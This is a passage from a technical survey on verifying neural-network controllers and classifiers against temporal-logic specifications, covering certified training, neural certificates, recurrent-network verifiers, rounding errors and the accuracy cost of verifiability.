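The method covers formulas that join any number of terms G[a,b] p and F[a,b] p with "and". Each p can combine statements about a single state with "and", "or" and "not". The method does not allow "until", and it does not allow one temporal operator inside another, as in the charging rule G F[0,10] charge. For a task of limited length, a designer could replace that rule with the stricter list F[0,5] charge, F[5,10] charge and so on, since every 10-second window contains one of these 5-second windows.

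Limits on the controller's actions shrink the set further. In one task, a robot moving in two dimensions must stay within 0.3 units of the origin from 12 to 15 seconds and can move at most 0.2 units per second along each axis. A robot 1.5 units away at 11 seconds hasn't violated this requirement yet, but it can't arrive in time. During training, the program repeatedly removes points where B is negative, so that the remaining set contains states from which the controller can still succeed.

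The final proof uses dense samples and a Lipschitz constant instead of bound propagation, as Hashemi and colleagues proposed for STL2NN. For the robot on the plane, every state and time must lie within 0.02 of a sample, which would take about 20 million points on a regular grid. The examples have one to three state variables, and time adds another dimension to the grid. The theorem requires a training loss of zero, but the program accepts a loss of up to about 10⁻⁴, which leaves a small gap in the proof.

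The guarantee ends with the last time window, after 15 or 16 seconds in these examples. As with other barrier functions, the check applies to one instant at a time and requires no unrolling.

### Networks as proofs for full LTL

Some formulas need more than a barrier or a Lyapunov function. G F charge, for example, sets no deadline for the robot's return. *Let a Neural Network be Your Invariant* (2025) handles any LTL formula by training a network that serves only as the proof. The paper verifies digital circuits that contain no neural network.

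The method first translates the opposite of the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace and looks for a violation. Some of the automaton's states are marked, and a trace violates the formula exactly when the automaton can visit marked states infinitely often while reading it. The certificate network gives an integer rank R to each pair of a circuit state and an automaton state. Together with a threshold κ, here an integer instead of a rate, it must satisfy:

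**R ≤ κ at every starting pair**

**from any pair with R ≤ κ, a step never raises R, and lowers it by at least 1 if the automaton's state is marked**

By induction, R never rises above κ. Each visit to a marked state lowers R by at least one, and R has a minimum because the circuit has finitely many states. The automaton can therefore visit marked states only finitely often, so no run of the circuit violates the formula.

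In the paper's example, a circuit counts up from 0. The signal a is on while the count is below 60, b is on when it equals 60, and the formula is a U b ("a until b"). One automaton state means "still waiting for b", and it is marked because waiting forever would violate the formula. Its rank, 61 minus the count, falls at every step. Another marked state means "a went off before b came on", and the automaton can never leave it. No rank can keep falling around that loop, so the network gives this state a rank above κ, and the proof shows that the circuit never reaches it. The same network serves as an invariant for the safety half of "until" and a ranking function for the liveness half.

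In Giacobbe and colleagues' earlier method, the network was only a ranking function, trained by gradient descent on random runs, so it could not rule out unreachable loops like this one. The newer method uses a mixed-integer solver to choose whole-number weights that satisfy the conditions on a set of examples. A second solver then checks the conditions for every possible step and returns any counterexamples for the next round. Training starts with a linear function for each automaton state and adds neurons when no linear function fits.

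The newer method completed 554 of 634 verification tasks (87%) on textbook hardware designs, with a limit of five hours for each. Linear functions alone completed 48%.

| Type of formula | Tasks | Neural certificates | nuXmv, a conventional model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 206 | 190 | 206 |
| Liveness | 219 | 192 | 180 |
| Both | 209 | 172 | 154 |

Conventional model checkers still have the advantage for pure safety because of decades of work on them. The neural method helps most with formulas that include liveness. Its final check relies on exact reasoning about bits, so these results do not carry over directly to a robot with continuous states and a neural controller.

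### The cost of more state variables

None of these training methods is guaranteed to produce a certificate that passes verification. If training fails, the controller may be unsafe, or it may be safe but need a certificate that the chosen network cannot represent or the verifier cannot prove valid.

The number of boxes grows steeply with the number of state variables. Halving a box along every coordinate gives 4 pieces in two dimensions, 256 in eight and 4,096 in twelve. After CT-BaB's training, α,β-CROWN examined 12 boxes for the pendulum with the strong motor, 154 million for the six-variable drone and 2.7 billion for the lidar drone. The controllers have only eight neurons per hidden layer, so large networks are not the cause of the high counts. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on neurons as well as states, but have not tested this in training.

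The lidar drone, with eight variables, is the largest system in these experiments, including those from 2025 and 2026. Fixed-horizon methods have computed enclosures for larger systems, with up to 72 variables. Those methods follow only the states reachable from a given starting region, whereas a certificate must satisfy its condition throughout the region it covers.

In return, a certificate can tolerate errors in the plant model for unlimited time. Suppose the real next state differs from the model's by up to δ, and V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then V at the next step is at most (1 − κ)V + Lδ. As long as the system stays in the verified region, V settles at or below Lδ/κ instead of 0. For the rotating recurrence, with V as the length, an error of 1 millimetre per step means the state settles within about 7 millimetres of the target and stays there.

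Linear plants allow a proof without boxes. Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, use a quadratic Lyapunov function and the fact that a ReLU's output always lies between 0 and its input. For a fixed controller, finding this function is a convex problem over matrices, and a solution proves that the system converges exponentially from every state. Their training is heuristic, so they accept a controller only after it passes a separate check. The method does not apply to the drones and pendulums above, because their equations contain sines and cosines.

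## Checking the trained model against the formula

After certified training, a separate verifier has to prove that the network satisfies the formula. Most of the verifiers in the previous sections handle one kind of rule each, such as a deadline or a safe region. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a verifier for controllers with memory that accepts any LTL formula, with or without a time limit.

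Their systems contain one or more agents, each controlled by a network that may observe only part of its environment. The environment can respond to the same action in several ways, for example because of wind, and the formula has to hold for every response. The verifier therefore tracks the state of the environment and the hidden values of every network. It requires piecewise-linear equations. ReLU networks are already piecewise linear, but sines and cosines in the equations of motion have to be approximated, so these proofs are also subject to plant-model error.

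### Formulas with a time limit

A formula with a time limit reduces to inequalities at particular steps. The verifier encodes each step of the system in a mixed-integer program, then searches for a trace that violates the formula. If no such trace exists, the formula holds.

The search has to check the whole formula at once. Traces A and B, for example, satisfied "eventually" at different steps, so checking each step separately would fail to prove the formula.

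Exact search is slow, so the program tries interval bounds first. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small recurrent network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1] and whose output z starts at 0:

**z_t = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z_{t−1})**

The rule is that z is at most 2 at step 3. The interval bounds allow z to rise by 1 at every step and reach 3, so they can't prove the rule. But they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the verifier can replace ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with x₁ + x₂ and remove one yes-or-no variable from the program. The exact search then finds that z stays at 0, because ReLU(x₂ − x₁) is never larger than x₁ + x₂.

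### Loops and invariants

Unrolling can settle some questions about unlimited time. A bad state at step 7 refutes "always safe", and a proof that every trace docks within 20 steps proves "eventually docks". Other answers need a loop or an invariant. In the table, "yes" means a method can give the answer for some systems, though it may return "unknown" for others.

| Method | Prove "always" | Refute "always" | Prove "eventually" | Refute "eventually" |
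|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling to a fixed depth | no | yes | yes | no |
| Loop search | no | no | no | yes |
| Invariant | yes | no | no | yes |

To refute "eventually p", loop search looks for a trace that returns to an earlier state without ever satisfying p. The system could then repeat the loop forever. The hidden values must also match, because a robot in the same place with a different memory may act differently.

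The pseudocode in the paper uses a weaker test, which checks only whether the system can reach the same state at two different steps. Suppose x starts anywhere in [0, 1] and increases by 1 at every step. It equals 1 at step 0 if it starts at 1, and at step 1 if it starts at 0, so the test reports a loop even though x grows forever on every trace. A sound program must require both visits to be on the same trace, as the paper's definition of a loop does.

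Some violations never loop. For example, if s starts at 1 and halves at every step, it never reaches 0 and never repeats a value. An invariant proves this violation. Because s is positive at the start and halving keeps it positive, "eventually s ≤ 0" is false.

Hosseini and colleagues look for invariants in two ways. A forward search starts from the initial states and keeps adding the states they can reach until a step adds nothing new. A shrinking search starts with every state in the allowed range and repeatedly applies the system's rule to the whole set until only safe states remain.

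Suppose s starts at 0, each step replaces it with s/2 + 1, and the rule is that s must never exceed 3. The forward search never finishes, because it keeps adding new values (0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on). If the allowed range is [−8, 8], the shrinking search narrows this to [−3, 5], then [−0.5, 3.5], then [0.75, 2.75]. So from any start in the range, s is below 3 after three steps and stays there. The trace from 0 is also safe during those three steps, so the rule always holds.

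An earlier method from Hosseini and Lomuscio's *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (2023) tests only one candidate invariant, the set of all safe states. The method fails if any safe state leads to an unsafe one, even if the system never visits that safe state.

For nested formulas such as G F charge, the newer methods assume that the verifier can already determine whether the inner formula holds. Hosseini and colleagues tested nested formulas only with time limits.

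### Results in four environments

The controllers in the experiments had one or two recurrent layers of 8 to 32 units and were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, without certified training. Each check had a time limit of 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours.

The only rule with "always" and no time limit was for a cart that balances a pole. The cart had to stay near the centre and the pole's angle had to stay below a limit, which ranged from 4.5 to 18 degrees. The verifier proved the rule for a controller with two layers of 16 units in less than 12 seconds per check. It refuted the rule for a controller with a single layer of 16 units in under three seconds per check. A controller with a single layer of 32 units was much harder to verify, although it had as many units as the two-layer controller. Two of its four checks timed out and another took 7,571 seconds.

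Checking "eventually" was slower. A pendulum had to swing up to a nearly vertical position, and the verifier searched up to 20 steps ahead. With a single layer of 20 units, the checks took from 36 minutes to almost two hours. With two layers of 10 units each, three of the four checks timed out. Interval bounds alone settled none of the pendulum checks.

The table gives run times in seconds for a comparison with older methods on a simulated moon lander. The lander's tilt had to be below 6 degrees at a given step. RNSVerify, a tool by Akintunde and colleagues, unrolls the recurrent network before verifying it. The recursive program is the 2023 method, which describes each recurrent step directly.

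| Step | RNSVerify | Recursive program | Recursive program with interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 8 | timeout | 336 | 193 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392 | 396 |

Interval bounds alone were enough to check the first three steps. By step 10, adding interval bounds made the recursive program 3.5 times as fast, well below the roughly tenfold speedup the paper reports for longer horizons.

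In the fourth environment, two or four agents had to cover landmarks without colliding. Nested formulas required one agent to reach a landmark and stay there, or to keep returning to a landmark. The horizon parameter went up to 9, and the run time grew almost exponentially with it.

### Replacing the memory with a range

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unrolling by turning each memory value into an ordinary input with a range that depends on the step. In their example, a network adds its input to its memory and applies a ReLU:

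**v_t = ReLU(v_{t−1} + x_t), with x_t in [−3, 3] and v₀ = 0**

The question is whether v can reach 16 within five steps. The candidate invariant is that the memory is at most 3(t − 1) when step t begins. It holds at step 1, when the memory is 0. If it holds at step t, the new memory value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so it also holds at step t + 1. At step 5, the memory is therefore at most 12 and v at most 15. The verifier needs only one copy of the network, with an extra input for the time.

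Their program, RnnVerify, searches for the slope of the range, which is 3 here. If an ordinary network verifier can't prove the invariant, the program widens the range. If the invariant holds but is too loose to prove the property, the program narrows the range. In layers with several memory values, each range depends on the others, so a mixed-integer solver finds all the slopes together.

A proof also holds for the recurrent network because the range contains every value the memory can take. However, a counterexample may rely on a memory value that never occurs, so it may not apply to the network.

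The tests used six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 neurons each, of which only 2 to 8 per recurrent layer had memory. The input was a fixed sound measurement, repeated for 2 to 20 steps, with changes of up to 0.01 in each coordinate. RnnVerify proved that the correct speaker stayed ahead of the runner-up in 1,919 of 2,850 cases, with a median time of 5.4 seconds. The other 931 results were inconclusive. Longer sequences were harder to verify because the ranges used to bound the memory values grow in proportion to time, while the real values usually level off. On a smaller network, RnnVerify finished a 180-step proof in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had no answer after 24 hours.

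### Extracting a finite-state machine

In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) learn a finite automaton that imitates the network, then check the automaton. Their networks accept or reject strings of symbols. For example, a network that recognises valid XML documents should reject any document in which an opening tag has no closing tag after it.

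A learning algorithm called L* runs the network on chosen strings and builds an automaton that classifies them the same way. A model checker then looks for a string that the automaton accepts but that violates the rule. If the network also accepts this string, it is a counterexample. If not, L* uses it to correct the automaton. A loop in the automaton can also reveal a family of counterexamples in which part of the string repeats any number of times.

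Here a counterexample found in the automaton also applies to the network, but a proof about the automaton does not. When the automaton satisfies the rule, the program compares it with the network on random strings, which gives only a statistical guarantee. That guarantee depends heavily on the lengths of the strings. If each string has a 10% chance of ending before each new symbol, the average length is nine symbols and only about 0.5% of strings have more than 50, so a network that failed on all of those longer strings could still count as 99% correct.

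*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) describes a way to avoid this comparison for agents that observe only part of their environment. An added layer rounds the network's hidden state to a short list of values, each −1, 0 or 1. With four values, the agent has at most 81 memory states. A program builds a finite-state controller from simulated runs of the rounded network. A model checker then determines whether this controller satisfies the formula with high enough probability on a finite model of the environment. If it doesn't, the program adds memory states or retrains the network.

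The guarantee covers only the extracted controller, so the designer has to run that controller in place of the original network for the guarantee to apply.

### The worst case

Verification is hard even for a ReLU network without memory. Jacoby and colleagues note that deciding whether some input within linear constraints leads to an output within linear constraints is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly, but no known algorithm finds a suitable one quickly in every case.

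A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns logic puzzles into networks whose inputs, between 0 and 1, stand for "false" and "true". For the condition "a or not b or c", a neuron can compute

**ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)**

This neuron outputs 1 if the condition is false and 0 if it is true. Other neurons can rule out values between 0 and 1 by computing a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero only when a is 0 or 1. An input that makes all these outputs zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could also solve every such puzzle quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools still settled all 100 instances, which had up to 100 variables.

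Hosseini and Lomuscio cite a proof that checking time-limited CTL formulas is PSPACE-hard for memoryless agents in an uncertain environment. This means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. CTL is a logic that can combine "in every possible future" with "in some possible future". The result doesn't carry over directly to time-limited LTL formulas, because a single bad trace can refute them.

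Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable: no algorithm can answer correctly for every system. A recurrent ReLU network with exact arithmetic can simulate any computer program by storing unlimited data in the digits of its hidden values. Hosseini and colleagues use an environment that just stores the agent's last action, and require one output to eventually exceed a fixed number. A verifier that always answered correctly could then decide whether any program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do.

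An earlier paper claimed the same result for agents without memory, but Hosseini and colleagues found an error in its proof. The proof builds a function with a jump out of ReLUs, which is impossible because any finite combination of continuous functions is continuous. The conclusion still follows from their own construction, because a memoryless agent can use the environment as memory if the environment stores the agent's last output and feeds it back to the agent at the next step.

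Undecidability means that no algorithm can decide every system. It doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems, such as the cart with the two-layer controller, and a verifier can return "unknown" when it can't decide. This is enough for certified training, because the designer needs only one network that performs its task and has a proof. The undecidability result also depends on unlimited precision. On a real computer, 32 hidden values of 32 bits each have at most 2^1,024 combinations, so an exhaustive search would eventually finish, but not in any practical amount of time.

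### Timeouts after certified training

Even certified training can leave a network too hard to verify in practice, as with the six image classifiers on which α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 checks unsettled. They belong to the 2026 competition's "Challenging Certified Training" benchmark, whose proposer trained them with MTL-IBP and ran these checks before the competition. The timeouts, at 1,000 seconds each, break down as follows:

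| Images and radius | Network | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Enough images timed out to affect comparisons between networks. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy. But if the wide network were robust on every image that timed out, its robust accuracy would be 74.61%, above the standard network's highest possible 72.62%. These results therefore don't show which network is more robust.

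For the competition, the proposer chose 60 of these checks, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which makes no splits, also found 11 counterexamples but no proofs.

Another benchmark, closer to temporal rules, tested the Lyapunov condition for a drone controller trained with CT-BaB, using a small neural network as the drone's model. α,β-CROWN and a newer tool, Vibecheck, settled all 80 checks, with about 27 seconds allowed for each, while no other tool settled more than nine. If a certificate reduces a rule about unlimited time to one step of a small system, that rule can therefore be easier to verify than one about a single image.

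### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. In the earlier example, a number starts at 1 and halves at every step, and the invariant proves that it stays positive forever. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, the smallest positive number is 2^−149, so the value becomes 0 by step 150 and the program violates the rule even though the proof is correct.

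The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the next number the format can store is 16,777,218. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves the number unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. So two graphics processors that add the same terms in different orders can give different results.

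In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit such errors. They searched for images close to the point where a complete verifier's result changes, and found misclassified images inside input sets that had been verified as safe. They also built networks whose weights caused an incomplete verifier to return wrong results.

The standard defence is outward rounding. After every operation, the verifier rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so that its own rounding can never make an interval too narrow. In the halving example, the lower limit would eventually round down to 0 and the proof would correctly fail. If the network might add numbers in a different order or use a different precision, the verifier must widen the intervals further to cover every possible result. PyRAT's developers say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary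 processor.

The competition's organisers face the same problem when they judge counterexamples. Since 2026, they have run every counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the network's output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns full points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise another tool's proof.

Rounding errors can grow over long horizons. If every step doubles the difference between two states, an error of 2^−24 grows to 1 after 24 steps. One rounding error can also change which of two nearly tied tokens a text generator outputs. Setting the target for the satisfaction margin above zero leaves some room for these errors, but knowing whether it is enough requires a bound on their total.

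### Satisfying the formula without doing the job

A text generator that always picks the end token first satisfies F[0,n] end. This is easy to prove for every input, but the generator is useless. Certified training can favour such solutions because a network that ignores its input has very tight bounds. The digit captioner that listed at most one digit for heavily altered images was a milder case of this problem.

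Rules of the form "whenever p happens, q must follow" have another loophole, because they hold automatically if p never happens. The rule about security lights is true in a house where the door never opens. Hardware engineers call this vacuous satisfaction and test for it with a second query. The designer would use the verifier to check whether "the door never opens" is also true of the system. If it is, the first proof doesn't show that the lights work.

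A designer can also add requirements, such as G[0,9] not end, which forces the generator to write at least ten tokens before it stops. A generator that writes "the" ten times and then stops still passes, so the designer has to measure how well the network does its task as well.

Sometimes the formula is too weak. The printed rule for the cart requires the pole's angle θ to satisfy θ ≤ ε, with no lower limit, so it allows the pole to fall over in the negative direction. This may only be a misprint for |θ| ≤ ε.

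## What verifiability costs in accuracy

Certified training lowered clean accuracy by eight percentage points in Jia and colleagues' review classifier. It lowered reward by 44% in Wu and colleagues' lane-following controller, but by only about 1% in Dathathri's cleaning robot. Such losses can come from having to satisfy the specification or from training for tight bounds. A verifier can also fail to prove properties that are true, which reduces the number of proofs.

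### Three sources of cost

A rule can forbid behaviour that the data or the reward favours. Suppose a robot earns a reward for cleaning a room six steps from its charger, and its rule allows at most ten steps in a row away from the charger. The round trip takes 12 steps and keeps the robot away for 11 of them, so a robot that follows the rule can't clean the room. No verifier can recover this reward, because any controller that earned it would break the rule.

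Training for tight bounds restricts what a network learns. For example, IBP gives the absolute-value network from earlier, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an upper bound of 2 on [−1, 1], although its true maximum is 1. If the property is y ≤ 1.5, training with IBP can make it provable by multiplying the output by 0.75, which lowers the IBP bound to 1.5. The network then outputs 0.75 at x = 1 instead of 1. Exact bounds during training would have proved the property without shrinking the weights, but using an exact verifier only after training would not restore the lost accuracy.

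Ordinary training would not change this network. Its outputs would all be correct, but IBP would still fail to prove that y ≤ 1.5. This failure lowers certified accuracy but not clean accuracy, and a perfect verifier would eliminate it.

### What image classifiers lose

The best measurements come from image classification. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) retrained the main methods in one program, using the same seven-layer network and tuning each method carefully. It also fixed errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation. Some of those programs normalised differently for the clean loss and the certified loss, so the two losses were in effect computed on different networks.

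The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training (PGD) and with MTL-IBP. All figures are percentages of test images.

| Images and radius | Ordinary: clean | PGD: clean | PGD: under attack | MTL-IBP: clean | MTL-IBP: under attack | MTL-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.18 | 98.44 | 98.37 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.74 | 94.55 | 93.90 |
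| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 | 35.93 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 35.97 | 28.49 | 27.73 |

The true share of robust images lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the gap between the last two columns is the most a perfect verifier could add to certified accuracy. For MTL-IBP, the gap is 3.28 points at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius and less than 0.8 in every other row. Missed proofs therefore reduce certified accuracy only slightly once a network has had certified training. For the adversarially trained networks, they could account for nearly all of the reduction, since the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each.

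Adversarial training aims at the same robustness but doesn't need tight bounds, so it helps separate the accuracy lost to robustness from the accuracy lost to tight bounds. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points, and MTL-IBP lowers it by a further 9.9. At the larger radius, the corresponding drops are 12.6 and 24.4 points. Tight bounds therefore appear to reduce accuracy more than robustness does. The split is approximate because an adversarially trained network may have weaknesses that the attack missed, and removing them might lower accuracy further.

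Mao and colleagues also measured how tight IBP's bounds were on each network. They approximated the network as locally linear and divided the width of the best possible box by the width of IBP's box, so a ratio of 1 means IBP's box is as tight as possible. At small radii, the methods with the highest certified accuracy produced networks with the lowest ratios, close to 0. These methods restricted the network less and relied more on the final verifier. At large radii, the ratios were much higher, and networks with similar ratios could differ a lot in certified accuracy.

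For 452 of the 10,000 test images of digits, none of six certified training methods gave a proof at radius 0.3. If the methods had failed independently, there would have been no such images. These images may lie too close to another class for any classifier to be robust on them, or they may be hard for IBP, which all six methods use.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, yet most papers report one network per method. Kaulen and colleagues argue that comparisons between methods therefore depend on which settings each researcher chose. In *CTBENCH*, for example, MTL-IBP beats SABR on both measures at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, with 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy against 77.86% and 63.61%. With other settings, Kaulen and colleagues got SABR to 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, which is about three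 points higher than the MTL-IBP network on clean accuracy and 0.3 points lower on certified accuracy.

They therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network in the search does better on one measure without doing worse on the other. For each method and dataset, they trained 300 networks in three runs of 100. A program used the results so far to predict which settings would extend the front most, trained a network with them, and updated its predictions. The settings included the learning rate, the schedule, the training radius, the strength of the attack and the weight on the certified loss.

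Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the search ranked networks by what IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN could prove. α,β-CROWN then checked a selection from the resulting front. For MTL-IBP at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, the rank correlation between the quick and the complete results was only 0.33 among the finalists, so the search may have passed over some good networks.

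The table shows the two ends of each front, with clean accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. The search excluded networks that fell below a minimum on either measure. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, the minimums were 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy.

| Images and radius | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
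| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
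| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

With ordinary training, the same network reaches a clean accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. Certified training lowers clean accuracy by about 8 points at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, 29 at the larger one and 6 on TinyImageNet, even at the end of the trade-off front that favours clean accuracy.

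At the two small radii, SABR has the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's lead is 1.8 points on TinyImageNet but only 0.12 on CIFAR-10, less than the half point that Kaulen and colleagues treat as a meaningful difference. At 8/255, plain IBP has the highest clean accuracy, and all four methods contribute to the combined front.

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent advances were smaller than the literature claimed, but their results support this only for large radii. At 8/255, MTL-IBP certifies 0.39 points more than IBP, which is five years older but includes Shi and colleagues' improvements here. On digits at 0.3, IBP scored slightly higher than MTL-IBP, 94.00% to 93.73%. At the small radii, however, MTL-IBP certifies almost nine points more than IBP, and the gains over older methods were larger than earlier papers had suggested.

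Tuning alone could matter as much as a new method. On TinyImageNet, the original SABR paper reported 28.85% clean and 20.46% certified accuracy, and the new search raised these to 40.61% and 28.86%. The best settings also depended heavily on the radius. On CIFAR-10, the MTL-IBP networks in the published selection used a certified-loss weight of 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255, and 0.2 to 0.5 at 8/255. The search covered only weights from 0.001 to 0.5, so a wider range might further improve the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy.

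The absolute numbers are too optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues, like earlier researchers, chose settings by their results on the test images. When they chose the settings on separate images, every front at 2/255 got worse.

### What boxes can represent

The loss from tight bounds might be unavoidable if networks that suit IBP could represent only poor classifiers. The absolute-value network suggests otherwise. Adding one more ReLU gives

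**y = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))**

On [−1, 1] this is still the absolute value of x, but IBP now finds the exact range [0, 1], because the outer ReLU cuts off the impossible values. The repair fails on some boxes, such as [−0.6, 0.6], where the true range is [0, 0.6] but IBP still gives [0, 1].

In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) prove that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any error δ above zero, some neural network approximates the function so closely that IBP's bounds on every box are within δ of the true ones. An earlier proof covered ReLU networks, and theirs covers most common activations. So any task that has a robust classifier also has a neural network whose robustness IBP can prove.

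In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove a limit on IBP that holds for ReLU networks of any size. Suppose the output must be negative at the points −2 and 2 and positive at 0. No ReLU network allows IBP to prove these signs at every radius below 1. The output of such a network would have to be 0 at −1 and 1, where the sign changes. Mirman and colleagues show that if a network has the same output at two points, IBP's interval for some smaller box strictly between them contains that output. The interval for some box inside (−1, 1) therefore contains 0, so IBP cannot prove that the output is positive there.

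The two theorems are compatible because the impossibility result demands proofs at *every* radius below 1. For radius 0.9 alone, two steep steps are enough:

**f(x) = −1 + step(x + 1) − step(x − 1), with step(z) = 2 − ReLU(2 − 10·ReLU(z + 0.1))**

Each step rises from 0 to 2 as z goes from −0.1 to 0.1, and IBP bounds it exactly. On [−0.9, 0.9], the first step is 2 and the second is 0, so IBP computes f as exactly 1. Around the outer points, it computes −1. Mirman and colleagues offer their theorem as an explanation for the accuracy gap in image classification, but the image benchmarks use a single fixed radius, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

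The second theorem holds at a fixed radius, but only for networks with one hidden layer. If neighbouring points are 2 apart with alternating labels and the radius is 0.5, IBP cannot prove the labels of nine or more points, even though such a network can classify them all robustly. The step function avoids this limit by nesting one ReLU inside another, which takes two hidden layers.

With tighter relaxations, a verifier can bound more functions exactly. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that linear bounds like CROWN's can be exact for every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable, including the absolute value, if the network computing it has the right form. But no relaxation that treats each neuron separately is exact for max(x, y), whatever ReLU network computes it. A training program can avoid this problem in the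 formula by applying "eventually" (a maximum over time) directly to the bounds, but not inside a controller that has to learn a maximum or minimum, such as the distance to the nearer of two obstacles.

### Existing and being found

A proof that a suitable network exists does not provide a way to train it. The known constructions add up small bumps on a grid whose number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the range of each pixel is divided into ten, an image of 784 pixels needs 10^784 cells. Wang and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient construction exists. Even converting an already robust network into one that IBP can verify would be hard.

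Gradient descent can also fail to move a misplaced step in the step network. If training starts with the first step at 0.5 instead of −1, the point 0 gets the wrong sign. The step's inner ReLU is off at that point and at the end of the box that sets IBP's lower bound, so the gradient with respect to the step's position is zero, and training doesn't move the step left. Training can still raise the constant −1, but this would eventually misclassify the outer points.

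The fixed architecture also matters, since the theorem puts no limit on the network's size. Baader and colleagues suggest that tighter relaxations would allow a given architecture to yield more good networks, if training could overcome the jumps in the relaxations' losses. Balauca and colleagues' results with smoothed losses at small radii are consistent with this.

### When classes overlap

Some of the accuracy lost to verifiability comes from the specification, and better training cannot recover it. Suppose cats lie evenly along a line from −1 to 0 and dogs from 0 to 1. A threshold at 0 classifies them all correctly. If every point may move by 0.1, the tenth of the cats and the tenth of the dogs nearest the threshold can cross it. Moving the threshold protects more of one class but fewer of the other, so no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 90%.

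Zhang and Sun (2024) derive a general limit on certified robust accuracy in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. The limit is based on the Bayes error, the share of inputs that even the best possible classifier gets wrong because the same input can belong to more than one class. Robustness requires each input's label to hold throughout its neighbourhood, which makes the classes overlap more and raises the unavoidable error.

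The clearest test uses two crescent-shaped classes of points whose distributions are known exactly. The limit on certified accuracy at radius 0.15 is 85.72%, and certified training reached 84.24%. The data therefore account for 14.28 of the 15.76 percentage points by which training fell short of 100%.

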